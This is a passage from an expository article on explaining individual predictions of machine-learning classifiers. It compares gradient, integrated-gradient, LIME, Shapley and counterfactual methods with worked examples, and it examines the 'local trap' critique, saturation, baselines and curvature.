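# Local traps in explanations of single predictions: why gradient, perturbation and counterfactual methods mislead

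## How a single prediction is explained

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of complex models intelligible to people. Much of the work concerns deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, but nobody can tell why the network produced an output just by reading them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a toy network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 weights.

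Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a score for a class. The $d$ numbers in the input are its features, such as the brightness of each pixel or an applicant's income and debts. A network that chooses among many classes computes a score for each and predicts the class with the highest score, so $f$ refers to the score of whichever class is being discussed. With two classes, a single score is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. In the two-class case, these are the inputs where $f(x) = 0$.

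A local explanation is an account of why a model gave its output for one input. It usually consists of attribution scores, one number per feature, which represent how much each feature mattered to that prediction. For an image, researchers draw the scores as a picture called a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation is instead a small change to the input that would change the predicted class.

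### What people want explanations for

The best-known successes of such explanations are in debugging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar fault in the winning system of an image-recognition contest, which recognised horses by a copyright watermark that the organisers and entrants had overlooked for years. Accuracy figures could not have revealed either fault, because the test data contained the same accidental clue as the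 training data.

Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who must act on a model's prediction of flu. A short list beside the prediction gives sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge of flu and then accept or overrule the prediction. This use of the list depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. If the list were plausible but did not match the computation, the doctor would trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

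Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help the people affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan and told that their income was £30,000 and that £45,000 would have been enough. This explanation is useful to the applicant but reveals almost nothing about how the model works, so an engineer looking for a watermark needs a different kind.

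Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. Perturbation methods measure how it responds when the feature is missing. Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the class.

### Tiny changes: the gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes with each feature at one input. For feature $i$ it is the partial derivative

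$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

the slope of $f$ at $x$ when $x_i$ moves and every other feature stays put. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at it by starting from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but very close to $x$ a linear function approximates it:

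$$f(z) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(z_i - x_i),$$

where $z$ is an input near $x$. The derivatives take the place of the weights. For their saliency maps Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign of each derivative and, in colour images, kept the largest value among a pixel's colour channels. The whole map costs one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

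Simonyan and colleagues turned gradient maps into boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, although their network was trained without labels for object position. This is evidence that high gradients tend to fall on objects, but it doesn't show whether they fall on the parts of the object that decided the prediction.

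A slope also leaves out the size of the feature's value. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that will be worth $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ in ten years, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts invested. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000, so the first now ranks higher. Gradient times input computes these contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient shows where to put the next dollar, while gradient times input shows where the final total came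 from.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method of the same name for image networks. The method takes gradients with respect to the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that each show where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that favour the class, with only 14 by 14 cells in two of the standard networks of the time.

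### Choosing a point of comparison

When we say that a feature contributed 10,000 dollars, we are comparing the actual outcome with one in which the feature was zero. Most attribution methods need such a comparison. The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that represents the feature's absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend using a baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they have in mind what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text.

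Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$, $b$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front is the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

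The scores then obey completeness, the requirement that attribution scores add up to the output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(b).$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement, and adding up all the steps gives the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the output's rise above the baseline. But completeness fixes only the total. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a curved path between the same two points yields the same sum but may divide it differently among the features.

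### Removing features

Perturbation methods remove or alter features and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the model's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output, a procedure called occlusion. The score for one feature is $f(x)$ minus the output when $b_i$ replaces $x_i$. This tests each feature only with all the others in place, whereas LIME and the Shapley value test it with many combinations of the others.

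LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches random groups of features off, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a surrogate model to the results. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. For images the "features" are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching one off means greying it out. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

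Each $z$ is an altered input, and $z'$ is a list with a 1 for each patch still present and a 0 for each patch removed. The surrogate $g$ is usually a weighted sum of the values in $z'$, and the fitted weights are the attribution scores. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so the closest altered inputs count most. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, and they recommend reporting how well the surrogate fits.

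The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. With features as the players,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket on the right is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs $v$ for every one of the $2^d$ groups, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally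 infeasible beyond about 20 features.

A trained network has no setting for "feature absent", so $v(S)$ needs a definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines it as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, and calls the resulting Shapley values SHAP. The baseline is then a distribution of inputs, and the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley value combines completeness, a zero score for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every group.

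Their Kernel SHAP estimates the values with LIME's own regression, but drops the complexity penalty and replaces the weighting $\pi_x$ with one that gives the most weight to groups containing nearly all the features or nearly none. LIME's weighting was a matter of judgement, and Lundberg and Lee show that it makes LIME violate completeness, consistency or both. However, the theorem guarantees a unique answer only for a given definition of $v$, so two analysts who fill in the absent features differently may get different answers.

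### The smallest change that alters the class

A counterfactual explanation requires a search through possible inputs. Wachter and colleagues look for an input $c$ that solves

$$\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(c) - t\bigr)^2 + D(x, c).$$

Here $t$ is the output the person wants, and the squared term penalizes outputs that differ from it. $D(x, c)$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. A program starts with a small $\lambda$, finds the best $c$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $t$.

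The choice of $D$ strongly affects which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation). A change of a given size therefore adds less to $D$ when the feature varies widely between people. The solution also tends to alter only a few features, which makes it easier to state in a sentence, but readers can wrongly conclude that the unchanged features didn't matter. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but race may also have mattered when the counterfactual changes only income.

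### A linear model, where the answers agree

Suppose a lender scores applicants with $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt in convenient units, and approves anyone who scores above 0. An applicant at $(1, 1)$ scores 1 and gets the loan. The baseline is $(0, 0)$, which scores 0.

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
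| Integrated gradients | (1 − 0) × 2 = 2 | (1 − 0) × (−1) = −1 |
| Occlusion | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − (−1) = 2 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Shapley value | average of 2 and 2 = 2 | average of −1 and −1 = −1 |

LIME without its complexity penalty gives the same pair, because a linear surrogate can match a linear model exactly. The scores sum to 1, so they satisfy completeness. In any linear model, a removal score is the slope times the distance from the baseline. The gradient matches the other scores here only because both features are one unit from the baseline. At $(3, 1)$ the gradient would still be $(2, -1)$, while removal would give $(6, -1)$.

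The counterfactual search is also related to the gradient. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest point on the decision boundary is $(0.6, 1.2)$. The change is $(-0.4, +0.2)$, which is the gradient $(2, -1)$ multiplied by −0.2, so the shortest route to refusal is directly opposite the gradient. With squared distance and a target of 0, the minimum of Wachter's objective approaches this point as $\lambda$ grows, with a score of about 0.17 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.02 when $\lambda = 10$. If $D$ is instead the sum of absolute changes, with equal spreads, the smallest change that reaches the boundary cuts income to 0.5 and leaves debt alone. Even in a linear model, then, the counterfactual depends on how distance is measured, although both versions most change the feature with the steeper slope.

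This agreement depends on the slope being the same everywhere. In a nonlinear model, the gradient reflects the slope at the input, removal scores reflect how the model behaves between the input and the baseline, and a counterfactual depends on how it behaves between the input and the decision boundary. The model can behave differently in each of these regions. Ancona and colleagues proved a version of this for gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline. Ideally, the scores of any group of features would add up to the drop in output when the whole group is removed, but a single score per feature can't capture what features do in combination. The three methods meet this ideal for every group only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case they all give the same scores.

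Explanation methods can disagree even when a model only multiplies two features. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the gradient and the occlusion scores are both $(1, 1)$. The occlusion scores add up to 2, although the output rises by only 1 from the baseline. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give $(½, ½)$. With the baseline at $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients gives $(0, 1)$, which assigns all the credit to the second feature. Sarpong and Commey work through both baselines and regard each answer as valid relative to its own baseline. Methods also often disagree on real networks, where there is no two-variable formula to check them against.

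## What a local trap is

Two methods that measure different things can disagree without either being mistaken. But Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* that gradient, perturbation and counterfactual methods often mark the wrong features, because they examine the model only near one input and fall into "local traps". A local trap is a direction or point that looks decisive near the input but does not lie on a short route to the decision boundary.

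The paper's first figure shows local traps on a plane with two features. Contour lines give the probability of the predicted class, like heights on a map, and a bold contour marks the decision boundary. The input is on high ground, and a good explanation is a short route down to the boundary. A gradient, or a perturbation of one feature, may give a direction that runs downhill at first but leads away from the boundary. A search that takes many downhill steps may end in a hollow, called a local optimum, where every further step leads up. Other searches reach the boundary by a long detour, so their explanations include features that did not need to change.

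Xie and colleagues attribute the detours to methods that look for "fault lines". In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) define a fault line as the smallest set of visual concepts that must be added to or deleted from an image to change its class. To turn a goat into a sheep, for example, their method adds wool and removes the beard and horns. Xie and colleagues argue that such methods search without global information. This criticism fits *CX-ToM* poorly, because that method finds its concepts by clustering image regions from the whole training set. Xie and colleagues also left fault-line methods out of their experiments, so their only support for the detour is the drawing.

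### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model's score for its predicted class is

$$s(a,b) = 0.9 - 0.2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi a}{2}\right) + 0.2b - 0.3b^2,$$

where $a$ can range from 0 to 2 and $b$ from 0 to 1.8. The class changes when the score falls to 0.5. The input is $(0,0)$, which scores 0.9.

The gradient there is $(-0.31, +0.2)$. Someone who reads these numbers as attribution scores would rank $a$ above $b$ and expect that raising $b$ would only strengthen the prediction. But raising $a$ lowers the score to 0.7 at $a = 1$ and then brings it back to 0.9 at $a = 2$, so $a$ alone can never change the class. Raising $b$ lifts the score slightly, to a peak of 0.93 at $b = 1/3$. After that the squared term pulls the score down, and it reaches 0.5 at about $b = 1.54$.

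Gradient descent takes small steps in the direction opposite to the gradient. Here it would raise $a$ and lower $b$, but $b$ is already at its minimum, so only $a$ moves. The descent stops at $(1,0)$ with a score of 0.7, because the slope in $a$ is zero there and raising $b$ would increase the score. A search that accepts a temporary increase could keep raising $b$ until it reached the boundary at about $(1, 1.22)$.

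| Route from (0, 0) | End point | Score | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 0) | 0.7, class unchanged | 1.00 |
| Descent, then raising b | (1, 1.22) | 0.5 | 1.57 |
| Raising b alone | (0, 1.54) | 0.5 | 1.54 |
| Nearest class change | (0.5, 1.32) | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The stubborn search changes $a$ twice as much as the nearest class change does. An explanation based on the search's end point would give the two features similar weight, although only $b$ can change the class by itself.

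### The retinal scan

Xie and colleagues work through only one real case, a cross-sectional scan of a retina. They had trained a standard image network to distinguish healthy scans from three kinds of disease, and used LIME to explain its prediction for a scan with a lesion. LIME marked a region at the top right of the image, entirely outside the tissue. Masking that region lowered the probability of the predicted class but didn't change the class. Masking the lesion lowered the probability sharply and changed the class. Masking both had about the same effect as masking the lesion alone.

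This matches the two-feature example. The region outside the tissue behaves like $a$, which lowers the score without ever changing the class, and the lesion behaves like $b$. But the result for both masks together is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability that is already very low cannot fall much further.

LIME's mark may also have a cause other than a trap. An earlier preprint by Xie, Chen and colleagues, *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding* (2023), attributes LIME's false regions on retinal scans to biased data or noise. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points to how LIME divides an image into patches before testing them. It reports that, on medical images, LIME favors sharp boundaries between patches, and that noise can distort the patches and so change which areas LIME marks.

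We also can't tell from one scan how common the problem is. LIME did rather well on the retinal scans as a whole. Xie and colleagues covered the pixels that each of ten methods rated highest and measured how far the probability fell. Only their own method, which guides its search with a model of the whole dataset, produced a larger average fall than LIME.

### The argument and its premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows:

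1. The right explanation of a prediction is the nearest change that alters the class.
2. The score surface of a deep network has many peaks.
3. Local methods follow the steepest descent from the input.
4. Local methods can therefore mark the wrong features.

Xie and colleagues say that the contours of a real decision function "can be highly non-linear and multi-peaked", but they do not measure any peaks. A trap does not require many peaks, since a single low ridge was enough to cause one in the two-feature example. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might classify other inputs. They prove that a gradient is not informative when the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are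 low. So a gradient alone cannot exclude a trap. Neither the theorem nor the drawing shows how often trained networks contain traps, which is an empirical question.

The premise about steepest descent holds for the plain gradient and for searches that always step downhill, but not for LIME, which greys out random sets of patches. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME with 50 patches per image, and if every set is equally likely, a typical altered image loses about 25 of them at once. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, LIME's weights resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch, which depend on slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. The retinal scan is therefore an awkward example for the argument, since the method that failed there does not follow the steepest descent.

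Large steps can also mislead. In the two-feature example, raising $b$ to 0.5 lifts the score to about 0.93, while raising it to 1.8 cuts the score to 0.29 and changes the class. A perturbation method would therefore show that $b$ matters only if its replacement value were well beyond the ridge. Replacing $a$ with 2 would leave the score at exactly 0.9, as though $a$ had no effect. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME and local Shapley values both do poorly at finding the locally important variables in a piecewise model, which follows different rules in different regions. The argument's conclusion still follows from a weaker premise, which is that every local method tries a limited set of altered inputs and that this set can miss the nearest class change.

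### Is the nearest class change the right explanation?

The argument depends most on its first premise, because a marked feature is wrong only relative to a right answer. One difficulty is that the nearest change depends on how distance is measured, as in the linear loan model. In the two-feature example, the nearest change by straight-line distance moves both features. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, that change has length 1.82, and raising $b$ alone is shorter, at 1.54. Feature $a$ is therefore part of the right explanation under the first measure but a false positive under the second.

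An input may also have several nearest changes that switch its class. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example with three features that are each 0 or 1. The model predicts class 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. The input $(1,0,0)$ gets class 0. Switching either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 1 changes the class, so there are two nearest changes. The prediction is class 0 whenever $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0, so a search that returned only the switch of $x_3$ would find a nearest change but leave out half the reason for the prediction. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual, some of which concern the system as a whole.

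Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how well attribution scores match class changes. They treat a feature as necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the class, and as sufficient to the extent that the class stays the same when that feature is fixed and the others vary. Using three datasets on income and credit, they took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest for each of 200 inputs and searched for counterfactuals. On the German credit data, which have 20 features, changing a single top feature changed the class in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three changed it almost every time. On two of the three datasets, fixing a top feature hardly hindered the search for counterfactuals.

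These results are poor for LIME and SHAP if the standard is the nearest class change. However, the comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against the other 17 together. Attribution scores also describe contributions to the output, and a feature can contribute a lot without being able to change the class alone. That standard suits an applicant who wants a loan next year, because they need a class change. But an engineer looking for a watermark wants to know about any irrelevant region that moves the score, even if it never changes a prediction.

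### Explaining the model or explaining the task

Masking the region outside the tissue lowered the probability, so the retinal network did respond to that region. LIME's map may therefore have correctly shown what influenced the network, but not what indicates the disease. The region might even help the network as a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the disease but lets the network cancel noise elsewhere in the scan.

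*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines this distinction for Shapley values, which depend on how the analyst fills in absent features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features. The observational version uses values that are likely given the known features, so if two features usually rise together, knowing one changes the value filled in for the other.

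The difference shows up even in a linear model. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under the interventional values, because the model never used it, but received some under the observational values, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

They then compared the two versions on a model of loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and, in that order, set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, which is what an applicant facing that model would want. They also took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40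 genes, because a sparse model may use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the better version depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the process that produced the data.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) is an extreme case of the second option. It estimates feature importance from the data and the predictions, without access to the model, so being true to the model is not an option.

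Xie and colleagues apply both standards to the retinal scan. They judge LIME's region false because it lies outside the tissue, which is a fact about the disease, and then test it by masking, which is an experiment on the model. A doctor would want the map to show the lesion, but an auditor deciding whether to trust the network should also see the region outside the tissue, because a method that removes it makes the network look more reliable than it is. According to the 2023 preprint, nobody knows whether the proposed remedy fully represents the model's behaviour.

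### Telling a trap from other problems

When a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, an explanation that marks the watermark is correct and the fault lies in the model. In a local trap, the explanation misleads even though the model may be sound. One way to tell the two cases apart is to change the marked feature as much as possible. If the class changes, the feature was decisive, even if it seems absurd. If only the score changes, and a smaller change elsewhere in the input does change the class, this is a local trap. The retinal scan partly fits both cases, because the class stayed the same but a sound network would probably not have reacted to that region at all.

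A local trap differs from random noise, which makes an explanation vary between runs. LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so it gives different results each time unless the user fixes the random seed (*Green LIME*, 2025). *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with the patches held fixed. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten patches averaged 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. More samples reduce this kind of error but do not remove a trap. The gradient in the two-feature example is exact and equals $(-0.31, +0.2)$ every time. A trap also differs from saturation, in which the slope is near zero and makes an important feature look unimportant.

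People can also manipulate models or explanations deliberately in order to mislead, whereas a trap arises without anyone intending it.

Explanation methods often disagree, which proves little by itself. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two conflicting explanations may both be valid relative to their own baselines, so showing that one is a local trap requires a further experiment on the model, such as masking the lesion. The experiment has to use the same model throughout, because *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with the same predictions can differ in their attributions.

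## Gradients: why the slope at one point misleads

By definition, the gradient correctly describes how a model's output responds to a tiny change in the input. But most people ask about larger changes, such as what the model would have predicted without the lesion or with a higher income. The slope at one point can mislead them if the output is flat there, or if the slope changes sharply nearby, is mostly noise, or reflects a part of the score that doesn't affect the classification. Most remedies average the slope over other inputs, so the explanation depends on which inputs they use.

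### Saturation

Suppose a model has two features and computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

The output grows with the sum of the features until it reaches 1, and then stays there. At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, so a tiny change to either feature has no effect and the gradient is $(0,0)$. But if both features were 0, the output would be 0. Occluding one feature at a time fails too, because the other feature keeps the output at 1.

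Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives a better answer. On the straight line to $(1,1)$ both features equal $\alpha$, so their sum reaches 1 at $\alpha = ½$. Both slopes are 1 in the first half and 0 in the second:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\, d\alpha = 0.5.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature version of this example and credit the observation to earlier work by Shrikumar and colleagues. They argue that every attribution method should satisfy a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and get different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this requirement, but any method that satisfies completeness meets it.

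Saturation is common in image networks. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) moved ImageNet photographs gradually from a zero baseline to the full image and recorded the class score. In three standard networks, the score made 90% of its rise in the first 28% to 49% of the path, on average. The plain gradient is the slope at the full image, which lies at the far end of the flat stretch that follows.

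We might expect integrated gradients to ignore the flat stretch, but Miglani and colleagues found that it often dominates. Across 2,500 photographs, the scores from the part of the path after the 90% mark were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as those from the part before it. The slopes for individual pixels remain well above or below zero there, but they cancel out in the total. A small addition to the example has the same effect:

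$$g(x_1,x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1+x_2) + 8\,(x_1 - x_2)\,\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the features are always equal, so the extra term is zero and the output is the same as before. But past the halfway point, the extra term has a positive slope in $x_1$ and an equal negative slope in $x_2$. The first half of the path contributes scores of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the second half contributes $(2, -2)$, so the total is $(2.5, -1.5)$. The scores still add up to 1, so completeness holds, but the whole difference between the two scores comes from the second half of the path, where the output doesn't change.

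To remedy this, Miglani and colleagues stop adding up slopes once the output has completed 90% of its rise. They compared how the output fell when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first with how it fell when they removed the lowest-ranked first. The gap between the two curves grew from 0.249 to 0.284 in one network and by less in the other two. These gains are modest, and the test may favour the remedy because it replaces removed pixels with zero, the value at which the path starts. The shortened path also accounts for only 90% of the output's rise, and the user has to choose the threshold. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes another method for this problem, which it describes as a saturation effect within path integrals.

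### Choosing a baseline and a path

Integrated gradients uses the slopes along a straight line instead of the slope at one arbitrary point, but a different path can give different scores. In the first example, a path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before it raises $x_2$ would give scores of $(1, 0)$, and the reverse order would give $(0, 1)$. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. That is a good reason to choose it, but it doesn't settle every case. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and an input of $(1, 3)$, the straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all the way along, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

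The choice of baseline matters even more. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, because its factor $x_i - b_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a black cat score zero however much the network relies on them. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi et al., 2025) cites work by Sturmfels and colleagues showing that black, white, blurred and random baselines can highlight entirely different regions of the same image.

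Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that even the way data is stored can change an explanation. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a second version for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. They adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer to compensate, so both networks give the same output for every digit.

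The loan model from earlier scores applicants with $2x_1 - x_2$, and the applicant is at $(1,1)$. If the lender subtracts 1 from every recorded amount, the applicant moves to $(0,0)$ and the formula becomes $2z_1 - z_2 + 1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the new values. The gradient is still $(2,-1)$, but gradient times input changes from $(2,-1)$ to $(0,0)$, and so does integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

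Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in their digit networks. The plain gradient maps were identical, but the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. Integrated gradients with a baseline of the darkest pixel value passed this test because the baseline shifted with the data. It failed when they added a checkerboard instead of a constant to every image, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanation.

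This is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it first appears. Zero stands for the darkest pixel value in the first network and the brightest in the second, so the first map compares the digit with a black image and the second with a white one. If the analyst shifts the baseline in the same way as the data, the scores do not change. Software often uses a zero baseline by default, which is risky because the user may not know what zero stands for.

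The points between the baseline and the input also cause problems, because many are unlike anything in the training data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) that gradients at such points are meaningless. Their method keeps every step close to the input by letting each feature change by at most a fixed fraction of its own value. They report an average improvement over other attribution methods of 38% in an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores, and of 12% in a deletion test.

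However, staying near the input brings saturation back. In the first example, the output is flat unless the features fall by more than 0.5 each on average, so any method that adds up gradients inside a smaller box gives $(0,0)$. Zhu and colleagues also count an input as off-distribution whenever the model no longer makes the original decision. This excludes everything beyond the decision boundary, including many ordinary inputs, so a method that follows this definition can't show what would change the class.

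### Curvature

A large gradient can also mislead if it changes direction nearby. Consider $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1.01, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so only $x_1$ appears to matter. At $(1, 1.01)$ it is $(0, 1)$, so only $x_2$ does. The points are about 0.014 apart, and the output is 1.01 at both. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour of constant output, and the contour joining these points has a right-angled corner between them, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

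Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved how far the gradient can turn between two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same output:

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; \ell(p,q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; \ell(p,q).$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\ell(p,q)$ is the distance from $p$ to $q$ along the contour, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the contour's maximum curvature. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ describes the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input.

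The usual activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Its graph has a sharp corner at 0, and these corners give the network's contours corners of their own, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

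The smaller $\beta$ is, the more softplus rounds off the corner and the smaller the bound becomes. Softplus replaces ReLU only when the explanation is computed, so the network's predictions stay the same. In the example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ equals $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With softplus and $\beta = 1$, the gradients at the two points are almost identical, at about $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$.

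However, the gradient now describes a smoother model than the one that made the prediction. At $(3,1)$ the smoothed gradient is $(0.88, 0.12)$, although the real model ignores $x_2$ until $x_2$ rises by 2. The result also depends on how the network is written. The formulas $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $½\,\text{ReLU}(2z)$ are always equal, but replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner of the second formula half as much as it rounds the first. Sundararajan and colleagues object to methods that give different explanations for two networks with the same outputs, and softplus smoothing can do that.

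SmoothGrad is an older method that smooths by brute force. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise,

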